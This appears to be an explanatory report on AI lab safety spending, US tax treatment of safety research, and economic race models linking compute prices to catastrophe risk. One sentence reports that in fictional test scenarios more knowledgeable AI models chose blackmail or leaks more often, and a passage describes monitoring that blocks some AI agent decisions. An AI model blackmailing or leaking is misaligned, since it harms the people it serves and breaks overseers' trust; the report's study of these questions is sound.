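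Anthropic has published more than most labs about how it uses its computing. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how labs divide their computing, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the estimate relies on best-effort labels.

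Anthropic calls the figure conservative. It excludes work that makes a model both safer and more capable, as well as the computing for safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety research also usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so safety could be a larger share of a lab's staff than of its computing. For example, if computing makes up 70% of a lab's research budget and pay makes up the rest, a lab that devotes 6% of its computing and 20% of its pay to safety spends about 10% of the budget on it.

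Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing that at least 73% of the company's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If all of that 73% was research and the July week was typical, safety research used about $240 million of the $5.56 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter. At that rate, the total would be roughly $1 billion a year, excluding staff pay.

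OpenAI's best-known figure for safety spending is a 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes this as 20% of OpenAI's "compute budget," which would be a much larger commitment. If OpenAI's computing power later grew eightfold, 20% of the original amount would be only 2.5% of the new total. OpenAI disbanded the team doing this research within a year, and one of the team's leaders wrote after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute."

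Outside checks could make such figures more reliable. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and customers. Auditors would check that each lab uses the computing visible to them as it claims, and that it has no other computing. Anthropic has said it will let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor these measurements. In a statement quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company describes computing as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

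Nothing yet requires labs to set aside a share of their resources for safety. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed with the White House to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but Gan points out that the agreement doesn't reserve any computing power for safety research.

### "Tens to hundreds of times more"

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that AI labs invest "tens to hundreds of times more" in capabilities work than in safety work. Their abstract gives no source, date or unit for this ratio, so it could refer to money, staff or computing. In an earlier version, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), they wrote of "paltry budgets" for safety. According to the blog's summary of their proposal, precise measures of safety investment don't exist yet, so the ratio is best treated as a rough judgment.

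At 20 to 1, safety gets just under 5% of the total, and at 200 to 1 it gets 0.5%. Anthropic's 6% implies a ratio of about 16 to 1 in computing, near the bottom of the range. But the ratio depends heavily on what counts as safety. If another 10% of Anthropic's research computing served both purposes and all of it counted as safety, the ratio would fall to about 5 to 1.

Other labs may well spend a smaller share on safety than Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually committed to it. Without comparable figures from those labs, the "hundreds" claim remains unproven.

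### How much would be enough?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year on this could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. He notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP per person. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. The average across his simulations was 8%, according to the news site DT Next.

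Jones also compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States accepted a loss of about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

One percent of US GDP is more than $300 billion a year, about 300 times the rough estimate for Anthropic's safety computing. Removing the whole 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for 340 million people, but nobody knows how much of the risk money can remove. Ten years of spending at 1% of GDP would cost a little over $3 trillion, so it would have to remove about a tenth of the risk to be worthwhile.

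Jones's figure also covers more than lab spending. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, explains that Jones considers two dangers: people using AI to kill on a huge scale, for example with an engineered virus, and AI itself wiping out humanity. Vaccine spending could reduce the first danger without appearing in any lab's safety budget.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has an even higher estimate, at least 10% of consumption every year, for a risk at the low end of expert opinion. That is a ceiling on a sensible budget, because it assumes the spending would make a good outcome certain.

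The other yardstick applies directly to labs. Gan reports that in a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research lagged far behind work on capabilities, and that making models more capable would not by itself solve some of the technical problems. Their figure is a judgment about priorities, not the result of a calculation like Jones's. A third of Anthropic's research computing would be more than five times the July share, but the proposal was about budgets, where the gap could be smaller.

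The effect of the extra money on safety is uncertain. In Gan's model, doubling the share of computing used for safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning about safety by only about a fifth, because half of that learning needs no dedicated computing and the rest has diminishing returns. Gan assumed these figures rather than estimating them from data.

### What the research credit leaves out

A safety project must first meet the credit's general test, described earlier, which requires experiments aimed at a new or improved product or process. It must also avoid a list of exclusions in section 41 of the tax code. Five of these matter most for safety:

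- Routine testing: Congress excluded ordinary quality-control testing and routine data collection.
- Research after commercial production begins: Treasury regulations set this point at when a product is ready for sale or use, or meets the company's basic functional and economic requirements. Fixing bugs in a finished product also falls under this exclusion.
- Social science: Congress excluded this along with the arts and humanities.
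- Funded research: a company can't claim research to the extent that someone else pays for it through a grant or contract.
- Foreign research: only work in the United States and its territories counts.

There appear to be no published rulings on AI safety work, so the table is based on an interpretation of the statute and regulations. It covers work that a lab does in the United States at its own expense.

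| Activity | Research credit | Research for the deduction? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Looks eligible if it serves a model or method the lab will use | Yes, on the same condition |
| Interpretability | Looks eligible for new tools or better models; doubtful if only for general understanding | Probably |
| Pre-release evaluation | Looks eligible if it tests the design; routine checks excluded | Yes, except routine checks |
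| Red-teaming | Looks eligible before release; doubtful afterward | Yes, when it tests the design |
| Monitoring released models | Developing a new monitor looks eligible; running it is excluded | Only developing the monitor |
| Studies of social effects | Mostly excluded | Doubtful |

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. When a lab tests new training methods for a model it plans to sell, the work looks much like any other product research. A theoretical paper about how a future AI might deceive people is harder to connect to a product. Philosophical work on which values a model should follow may fall under the humanities exclusion.

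Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often one that their lab has already released. The lab can argue that this work is research for its next model, which is a different product. That argument is stronger if the lab can name a tool or training method that it hopes to get from the work.

Whether pre-release evaluation counts as research for tax purposes depends on what the tests are for. If a lab checks whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, changes the training if it would, and tests again, it is experimenting on the model's design. If the lab runs the same automated tests before every release just to record the scores, they look more like quality control.

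The timing is also uncertain. A model might meet all of a lab's commercial requirements before its safety tests, and the IRS could then argue that commercial production has begun. The lab could reply that passing the tests is one of its requirements, which would be easier to show if its written release policy says so. A lab that already uses the model internally has a harder case, because the regulations cover readiness for use as well as for sale.

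The same issue affects red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Before release, the attacks can help the lab choose between designs. After release, the IRS could treat them as a search for bugs in a finished product. A special rule can let drug companies count testing after approval as research if they are looking for a new use or dosage, but AI developers have no equivalent rule.

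Monitoring is mostly an operating cost. In August 2026, one Anthropic system checked more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so most urgent ones. Inventing such a system could earn the credit, but running one on customers' conversations normally wouldn't, nor would paying the reviewers. When the agents are doing research, a lab could try to claim the reviewers' pay as research support.

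A study of whether chatbots make people lonelier or put them out of work is probably social science. A lab would have a better claim that its work counts as research under tax law if it compared three training methods to find out which makes a chatbot least likely to flatter its users. Even though the lab would measure people's reactions, it would be using computer science to improve a product.

The exclusions make the credit worth slightly less for safety than for capabilities work. Suppose a lab spends an extra $100 million on safety: $60 million on eligible wages and rented computing, $20 million on eligible work by outside evaluators, and $20 million on monitoring and social studies, which don't qualify. By the earlier calculations, the credit is worth about $4.6 million after the cut in deductions. It would be worth $6.3 million if the lab spent the full $100 million on eligible wages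 and rented computing for capabilities work.

That difference matters less than the small share of a lab's research that is safety work. If safety work makes up 6% of a lab's qualifying costs, about 94% of its credit supports other research.

### The deduction treats foreign safety work differently

Whether the IRS counts safety work done in the United States as research hardly matters, because a lab can deduct its staff's pay immediately either way.

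The definition of research matters for work abroad, where the 15-year schedule applies to research costs but not to ordinary expenses. Levy and Christenson note that the 2025 tax law kept the existing definition of research costs, so the IRS's 2014 regulations remain a useful guide. Under those regulations, ordinary quality-control testing isn't research, but testing whether a product's design is appropriate can be. IRS guidance from 2023 also treats software testing as part of development until the software is ready for use or sale.

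If a US lab directly employs a safety team in London and the team spends $10 million testing the design of an unreleased model, the slower deduction costs the lab about $850,000 at an 8% discount rate. The lab can deduct the same amount immediately if the team spends it on routine checks or on monitoring released models. Neither kind of work earns the US credit, though the design tests might qualify for the British one.

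### Outside evaluators

A nonprofit evaluator normally pays no income tax, so neither a deduction nor a non-refundable credit helps it. Missing the credit puts it at a disadvantage, but missing the deduction doesn't, because it pays no tax on its grants. On an extra $10 million of eligible research pay, the credit is worth about $630,000 to a profitable lab and nothing to the nonprofit.

Small start-ups can use the research credit against payroll tax. Nonprofits also pay payroll tax, but Congress excluded tax-exempt organizations from that option. Even if the government paid the credit in cash, many nonprofit evaluators would get little from it under the current rules, because research paid for by grants counts as funded research, which doesn't qualify.

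An evaluator can also risk part of its tax exemption by doing routine work for labs. Under Treasury regulations, the ordinary product testing that companies do as part of their business doesn't count as scientific research that qualifies for exemption. An evaluator that sold such tests could owe tax on the profit. Congress separately exempted organizations that test products for public safety, but donors can't deduct gifts to a group that is exempt only for that reason.

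A company that hires an evaluator can deduct the fee, and can count 65% of it toward the research credit if the work is qualifying research done in the United States. To claim the credit, the company must sign the contract before the work begins, have a right to the results, and pay even if the research fails. That right need not be exclusive, so the evaluator can publish its findings. A for-profit evaluator generally can't claim the credit for the same research, because the client has funded the work.

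The credit is worth about $410,000 to the lab on a $10 million fee for eligible tests. If the lab hires a London evaluator to do the same tests there, it gets no US credit, and having to deduct the fee over 15 years costs it about $850,000. The American evaluator is therefore cheaper by about $1.26 million, or almost 13% of the fee.

Tax law treats a company's gifts to a nonprofit AI evaluator less favorably than fees for testing. Since the start of 2026, a corporation has been able to deduct charitable gifts only to the extent that they exceed 1% of its taxable income. A company with $10 billion of taxable income whose only gift is $50 million to an evaluator can't deduct any of it. If the company pays the evaluator $50 million for testing instead, the deduction alone saves it $10.5 million in tax. An evaluator that refuses fees from labs to protect its independence therefore has to ask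 them for gifts, which cost them more after tax, or raise money elsewhere.

Companies get better terms for funding basic research, meaning research without a specific commercial aim. A separate part of the credit gives them 20% of what they pay universities and certain scientific nonprofits for this research, above a base amount. This could cover theoretical alignment work too far from any product to earn the ordinary credit, but not social science or research done abroad.

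## Does cheaper compute make AI developers more or less careful?

Most of the tax breaks described so far make computing cheaper whether a lab uses it for capabilities or safety. In economic models of AI races, this can make labs either more or less careful, depending on quantities that nobody has measured. In the model that studies computing prices most directly, a price cut as small as the one from expensing would hardly change the risk. Making only safety work cheaper looks better, although labs respond partly by racing harder.

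### A race with a choice about safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a competition between labs to build a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system. Each lab buys computing at a price *r* per unit and divides it between performance and safety. The labs choose at the same time, each picking the amounts that are best for it given what the others do.

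A lab's performance, *p*, depends on the computing it puts into performance, *X*ₚ:

*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^β

*B* is the lab's productivity, and β is how well performance scales with computing. If β is 0.5, a lab needs four times the computing to double its performance.

Safety, *s*, is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of safety. It depends on the computing the lab puts into safety, *X*ₛ, and on how powerful its system is:

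*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^α · *p*^(−θ)

*A* and α play the same role for safety as *B* and β do for performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance increases. If θ is 1, a lab that doubles its performance without adding any safety computing halves its odds of a safe outcome. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect safety. θ can be negative when customers want only safe products, as with self-driving cars.

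A lab's chance of winning the race, *q*, is its share of all the labs' performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1, unless some lab causes a disaster. In that case nobody gets the prize and each lab bears a cost *d*. If σ is the chance that no lab causes a disaster, a lab's expected payoff is:

*u* = σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

With two labs, each at odds of 9 to 1, σ is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Jensen and colleagues also study a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

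A lab that moves computing from safety to performance improves its own chance of winning, while its rivals share the added danger. Each lab therefore takes more risk than it would if the labs decided together.

### When more computing means less safety

If computing gets cheaper, labs can afford more safety work. They can also afford more performance, which makes safety harder to achieve. To see which effect is larger, put the formula for performance into the formula for safety:

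*s* = (*A*/*B*^θ) · *X*ₛ^α · *X*ₚ^(−θβ)

Now multiply both kinds of computing by the same number *c*. The odds of safety change by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). If θβ is larger than α, the exponent is negative and more computing makes the odds worse. Cheaper computing therefore lowers safety when:

θ > α/β

This argument assumes that a price cut raises both kinds of computing in the same proportion. The payoff formula implies that it does at first. For given odds, identical labs want to spend a fixed amount on each use, whatever the price of computing, so halving the price doubles both quantities. The labs then adjust their spending as the odds change.

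Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1. A lab starts with a 90% chance of safety, or odds of 9 to 1, and then doubles both kinds of computing. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to about 7.6 to 1, an 88.3% chance of safety. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to 10.7 to 1, or 91.5%.

The labs soften these changes by putting a larger share of their computing into safety as the danger grows. With two identical labs, θ at 1.5 and nothing to lose from a disaster except the prize, halving the price of computing lowers each lab's chance of safety to 89.1%. Without this adjustment, it would fall to 88.3%.

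The threshold depends on how well safety research scales. If α were only 0.25 in this example, cheaper computing would lower safety whenever θ was above 0.5.

### How much difference would expensing make?

Expensing is worth about 2.6% of the price of a server, as an earlier section showed. On a fixed budget, a price cut of that size buys 2.7% more computing. The table compares this with doubling, before the labs adjust:

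| Computing for both uses | Chance of safety if θ = 0.5 | Chance of safety if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 90% |
| 2.7% more | 90.06% | 89.94% |
| Twice as much | 91.5% | 88.3% |

The tax break changes the chance of safety by 0.06 percentage points, up or down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lab's computing doubles every six months, so 2.7% more computing is about one week's growth.

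A change this small would still matter if the disaster were human extinction. At the previous section's value of $34 trillion per percentage point of risk, 0.06 points would be worth about $2 trillion, several times the official ten-year cost of bonus depreciation. But the 90% starting point is only an illustration, and without knowing θ we can't tell whether the $2 trillion would be a benefit or a cost.

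In another model, the answer depends on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of a critical number of firms and lowers it on the other.

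Below that number, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway. When there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety because each firm can spend more on both safety and capabilities, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work. A general tax break for computing is therefore less worrying if only a few labs are racing, but nobody knows the critical number for the real industry.

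### Helping one lab

A government could also subsidize computing for only one lab. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as the government likes. The other labs can hardly compete, so the subsidized lab no longer needs to rush and can use its cheap computing for safety.

A moderate subsidy can reduce safety. Unless θ is low, safety at first falls as one lab's computing gets cheaper, because the lab buys more performance as well as more safety while its rival is still close enough to be a threat.

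It also matters which lab gets the help. Jensen and colleagues tested subsidies that halve the price of computing when one lab is twice as productive as the other at improving performance:

- If θ is very high, the safest policy is no subsidy at all. If the government does subsidize someone, it should choose the more productive lab.
- If θ is moderately high, subsidizing only the more productive lab is the safest option. Its larger lead takes off some of the pressure to cut corners.
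- If θ is low and any lab can cause a disaster, helping the more productive lab is worse than helping the other one. Both labs would otherwise invest a good deal in safety, but a wider gap leads the weaker lab to cut corners.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that labs cut corners when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to whether their opponent had played safe. Participants had much less at stake than a lab's managers do, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

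Subsidizing the lab that worries most about safety is not a reliable policy either. Jensen and colleagues compare a lab that correctly believes safety is hard to achieve with one that thinks it is easier than it is. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidizing the worried lab is better when the two labs' beliefs are far enough apart, but can be worse when they are closer.

When the labs disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often safer, surprisingly, to subsidize the less worried one. That lab will cut corners to catch up if it falls behind, whereas the more worried lab won't give up much safety even when it is behind.

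Expensing already favors profitable companies over loss-making labs, but their 2.6% advantage is far too small to shut out rivals. The encouraging result about very large subsidies therefore gives no reason to think this advantage makes the race safer.

### Making only safety cheaper

In Jensen and colleagues' model, each lab pays one price for all its computing. The calculations in this part extend that model by setting a lower price for safety computing, and are not results from their paper.

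If only safety computing gets cheaper, labs buy more of it and have no direct reason to buy more performance. In the earlier example, a lab that doubles only its safety computing raises its chance of safety from 90% to 92.7%, whatever the value of θ. A 20% price cut lets a fixed safety budget buy 25% more safety computing, which raises the chance to 91.0%.

Labs wouldn't keep their budgets fixed, however. When a disaster becomes less likely, the winner is more likely to enjoy the prize, so each lab has more reason to compete for it. For two identical labs with θ at 1.5 and no cost of disaster beyond the lost prize, a 20% cut in the price of safety computing has these effects:

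| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety computing | 100 | 120 |
| Performance computing | 350 | 363 |
| Each lab's chance of safety | 90% | 90.6% |

Labs buy 82 cents' worth of extra safety computing for each dollar of subsidy. They also buy 53 cents' worth of extra performance computing, which the government doesn't directly subsidize. The subsidy speeds up the race but still makes it safer overall.

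These amounts depend on the assumed values. The calculation also assumes that the government can tell safety computing from performance computing. If labs could claim the subsidy on both, it would become a general price cut and lower safety whenever θ was above the threshold.

Gan finds a similar rebound in a model of three racing labs, using a scenario in which the race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk to 63% if the labs didn't speed up, but they do, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

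Forcing every lab to use 25% of its computing for safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk in that scenario to 53.6%. A rule that sets the pace of capability research for all labs lowers it to 6%. These percentages aren't predictions, because Gan assumed the main inputs or took them from a forecasting group's judgments, but they suggest that safety spending is a weak substitute for slowing down when labs are free to race.

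When chips are scarce, extra computing for safety has to come from some other use. In the computing paper discussed in the previous section, Gan compares taking it from customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, with taking it from capability research, which delays them. Taking it from customers and doing more of the safety work early cuts the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during the period. But a regulator makes the choice in that model, and a subsidized lab might choose differently.

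Cheaper safety research could also help labs hold back voluntarily. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can race or pause while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the firms get too far ahead of safety knowledge, they risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Faster safety progress makes mutual restraint possible in more circumstances, even without government intervention. But even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can, each may still race because it expects the other to.

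*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that for everyday harms such as toxic output or bad legal advice, subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, at public expense. Fines and audits also raise safety investment but reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI.

Tsoy's model has one AI lab that sells access to competing businesses, which can do further safety training themselves. If they already do some, a modest subsidy to the lab doesn't change the total amount of safety training, because the businesses cut back by as much as the lab adds. A subsidy to the businesses does raise the total, by 16% for a 20% subsidy if accident costs fall with the square root of the amount of safety training. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and a lab's customers probably couldn't do much about those with their own training.

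### Rewards and penalties

A government could reward labs that behave safely or penalize those that don't, instead of paying for safety work. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two in a model of a race that lasts many rounds. Teams choose between safe development, which is slower and costs more, and unsafe development, which is faster but can end in a disaster that wipes out the team's gains. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy does better.

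If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the prize is very large, there are three possibilities:

- If the chance of disaster is above 78%, teams choose safety without any intervention.
- If it is between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, but unsafe development spreads.
- If it is below 33%, unsafe development is better for the teams as a group because the extra speed is worth the risk.

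Incentives are therefore useful only in the middle range, where penalties usually work better than rewards. Slowing an unsafe rival can promote safety even if it slows the punishing team just as much, but a reward works only if it speeds up the safe partner more than it slows the giver. For example, if the giver loses 0.5 units of speed and the partner gains 1.5, a rewarding team can compete with an unsafe one when the chance of disaster is above 56%, instead of 78%.

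Penalties do more damage when the risk is low, because they can suppress fast development that was worth the risk. Rewards don't have this problem, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is. They consider penalties potentially stronger when the risk is clearly high.

These findings don't carry over directly to tax policy. Jensen and colleagues describe the work as a study of government taxes and subsidies, but its rewards and penalties come from competing teams, which lose speed when they use them. Teams that give rewards do worse than safe teams that only accept them, so rewarding never becomes common. A government isn't in the race, so giving rewards wouldn't put it at the same disadvantage.

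The rewards also speed up everything a safe team does, so the closest tax equivalent is a general tax break for labs that meet a safety standard, rather than a credit for safety spending.

Han and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines a race in which a catastrophe hurts every competitor equally and the winner takes nearly everything. Each competitor would suffer the same harm whoever caused the catastrophe, so the size of that harm doesn't affect its decision to race. Labs may therefore race even at levels of risk where the teams in Han's model would choose safety.

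### What the price model leaves out

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the prize has a fixed value however powerful the winning system is, so a lab with an overwhelming lead turns to safety. A real lab could earn more from a better system even if it had no rivals, and might use its cheap computing to build one instead of improving safety. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result about very large subsidies wouldn't strictly hold in that case.

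The number of labs is also assumed to be fixed. If cheaper computing brought in a third lab with the same 90% chance of safety as the first two, the chance of avoiding a disaster would fall from 81% to 73%, a far bigger change than the price effect of expensing. In Gan's scenario, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

Lower costs don't always lead firms to enter, however. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead firms to release AI too early, but can also lead them to stay out while they learn from their rivals' experiments.

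Jensen and colleagues got most of their results about subsidizing a single lab by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values and keeping the claims that held in every case they tried. They describe these as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results. The condition on θ has a firmer basis because it follows from the scaling argument.

Computing is also the only input in the model. Real labs need researchers as well, and a lab short of safety researchers might not be able to do much more safety work with extra chips.

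Researchers have studied in detail how performance scales with computing, but they know much less about how safety does, and this is the largest gap in the measurements. Jensen and colleagues cite one encouraging finding, that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve similarly as they get larger. But a test of how often a chatbot gives harmful answers doesn't measure the odds of a disaster. To estimate θ, researchers would need to know how much more safety computing each new generation of models needs to stay as safe as the last, and labs don't routinely publish that.

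## Can a tax credit pay for safety work without paying for capabilities?

A tax credit for safety work would probably lead labs to do more of it, but no definition of "safety" would keep all the money out of capabilities work. A credit on a lab's whole safety budget pays mostly for work the lab would have done anyway. A credit only on increases in that budget costs much less, but in its simplest form it gives labs little reason to do more safety work.

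### The proposals

ARI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has the most concrete plan. It would give AI developers a 25% credit for research in eight areas: safety, alignment, security, transparency, governance, fairness, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. To claim it, a developer would have to:

- spend more on this research than it did the year before
- publish the findings, with redactions for security
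- keep a public policy on how it manages the risks of its models.

The credit would expire after ten years, and the IRS would run it with advice from other agencies. In March 2025, ARI began pushing Republicans to put the credit into the budget bill that became the 2025 tax law, Axios reported, but Congress left it out.

The law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety research. According to TaxProf Blog, a 2025 draft of their article counted alignment research, interpretability, testing against attacks and staff training in secure design as safety spending. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) gives an example of the customer incentive, in which a business would get a 10% credit on its bill from any AI provider with a safety certificate.

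The customer credit would fund capabilities the most. If every customer had claimed 10% on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, the credit would have cost about $1.3 billion, and much of that would have subsidized AI use in general. The credit favors safety only while some competing products fail the certification.

Taking back safety credits after a serious accident would penalize only labs that had claimed them. A lab that had claimed $30 million a year for three years would have to repay $90 million, while a lab that had never done any safety work would have no credits to repay. The 2025 draft also included tax surcharges for preventable risks, which could apply to both labs.

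*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting companies deduct an extra 50% of safety researchers' pay, which would save them 10.5 cents per dollar of pay at the 21% tax rate. The post lists the idea's difficulties and concludes that it does not look promising so far.

No bill in Congress appears to contain a tax credit for safety research. The closest is probably the 30% credit for training employees in AI, up to $2,500 per person a year, described in BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three most serious bills on frontier AI would instead set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

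A credit does have one political advantage over those bills. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

### The whole amount or the increase?

Suppose a lab's safety spending rises from $100 million to $120 million. A 25% credit on the whole amount costs the government $30 million, and a 25% credit on the increase costs $5 million. The cost of each extra dollar of safety work depends on how much of the increase the credit caused:

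| Share of the increase caused by the credit | Extra safety work | Cost per extra dollar, credit on all $120 million | Cost per extra dollar, credit on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $20 million | $1.50 | $0.25 |
| Half | $10 million | $3.00 | $0.50 |
| A quarter | $5 million | $6.00 | $1.00 |

If the credit also reduced the lab's deductions, as the research credit does, these costs would be about a fifth lower.

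ARI's plan uses the more expensive design, a credit on all safety spending rather than just the increase over last year. A developer must spend more than it did last year to qualify, but the credit then covers the full amount. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, an explainer for ARI, Haykel applies the 25% rate to all $40 million of a fictional developer's safety spending and gets $10 million. Haykel also describes the $10 million as income that becomes exempt from tax, which would be worth just $2.1 million. ARI's own memo calls it a credit, so the full $10 million is the more natural reading.

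Arbel's essay doesn't specify a rate for the research credit or which version it would use. It bases its proposal on the US credit for rare-disease drugs, which applies to all qualifying costs. The extra deduction proposed on LessWrong would also apply to the whole salary.

ARI's threshold is easy to exceed. A lab that spends $100 million on safety two years in a row gets nothing in the second year, but one extra dollar would earn it $25 million. If it instead alternates between $50 million one year and $150 million the next, it gets $37.5 million every second year without spending more overall. A lab can also qualify while safety's share of its research budget falls. If that budget doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion and safety spending rises from $100 million to $120 million, the share drops from 5% to 3%, and the lab still collects $30 million.

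By contrast, the credit on the increase gives a lab little reason to spend more. An extra dollar of spending earns 25 cents but, as with the research credit, raises the base for later years. Here, that reduces the next year's credit by the full 25 cents, so at an 8% discount rate the lab gains less than 2 cents.

The two versions would therefore produce different increases, although the table assumes they are the same. The cross-country estimate discussed earlier implies that research spending eventually rises roughly in line with the fall in its cost. Take a lab whose safety spending would grow by 20% a year anyway, from $100 million to $120 million. On that estimate, a credit on the whole amount would raise the $120 million to $160 million and cost $40 million, or $1 per extra dollar. A credit on the increase would raise it by only about $2.3 million and cost $5.1 million, or about $2.25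 per extra dollar, because most of the money would reward growth that would have happened anyway.

A better base would be a fixed share of the lab's total research spending. With a base of 5%, a lab with a $2 billion research budget and $120 million of safety spending would get 25% of the $20 million above the base, or $5 million. If its budget doubled and its safety spending stayed at $120 million, it would get nothing. An extra dollar of safety work would earn the lab nearly the full 25 cents every year, while an extra $100 million of capabilities work would reduce its credit by $1.25 million. But a lab far below 5% would get no credit for a small improvement.

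### When safety work improves the product

Some safety research has made AI much more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on this method, and it helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. A 25% credit for similar work today would pay labs to improve their products.

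Safety work is hard to define, and its results are hard to measure separately from capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models on safety benchmarks (standard tests) and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rise with general capabilities and with the computing used in training. A lab could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety.

Newer studies are more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether they are unsafe. Its correlation with general knowledge depended on the scoring method. The correlation was strong for average accuracy on safe and unsafe records (0.71, where 1 is a perfect match), but only 0.16 for the share of harmless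 records that a model recognized as harmless. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, models with more knowledge tended to choose blackmail or leaks more often.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, likewise concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated. Training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' weaknesses by much more than general improvements in capability would predict. More capability can also mean less safety by definition. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help someone design a weapon.

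So there is distinct safety work for a credit to pay for, but it is difficult to exclude other work. Gan notes that outsiders can measure how much computing a lab uses, and that a cloud company can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder.

By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic's safety computing would have earned a credit of about $60 million in the second quarter of 2026. If work that serves both safety and capabilities had taken up another 10% of research computing and also qualified, the credit would have been about $160 million, and the additional $100 million would have gone to work that Anthropic has commercial reasons to do anyway.

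Arbel argues that labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. This is a fair reply to the fear of diversion, but a lab could still claim the credit, without any scheme, for useful work it was going to do anyway.

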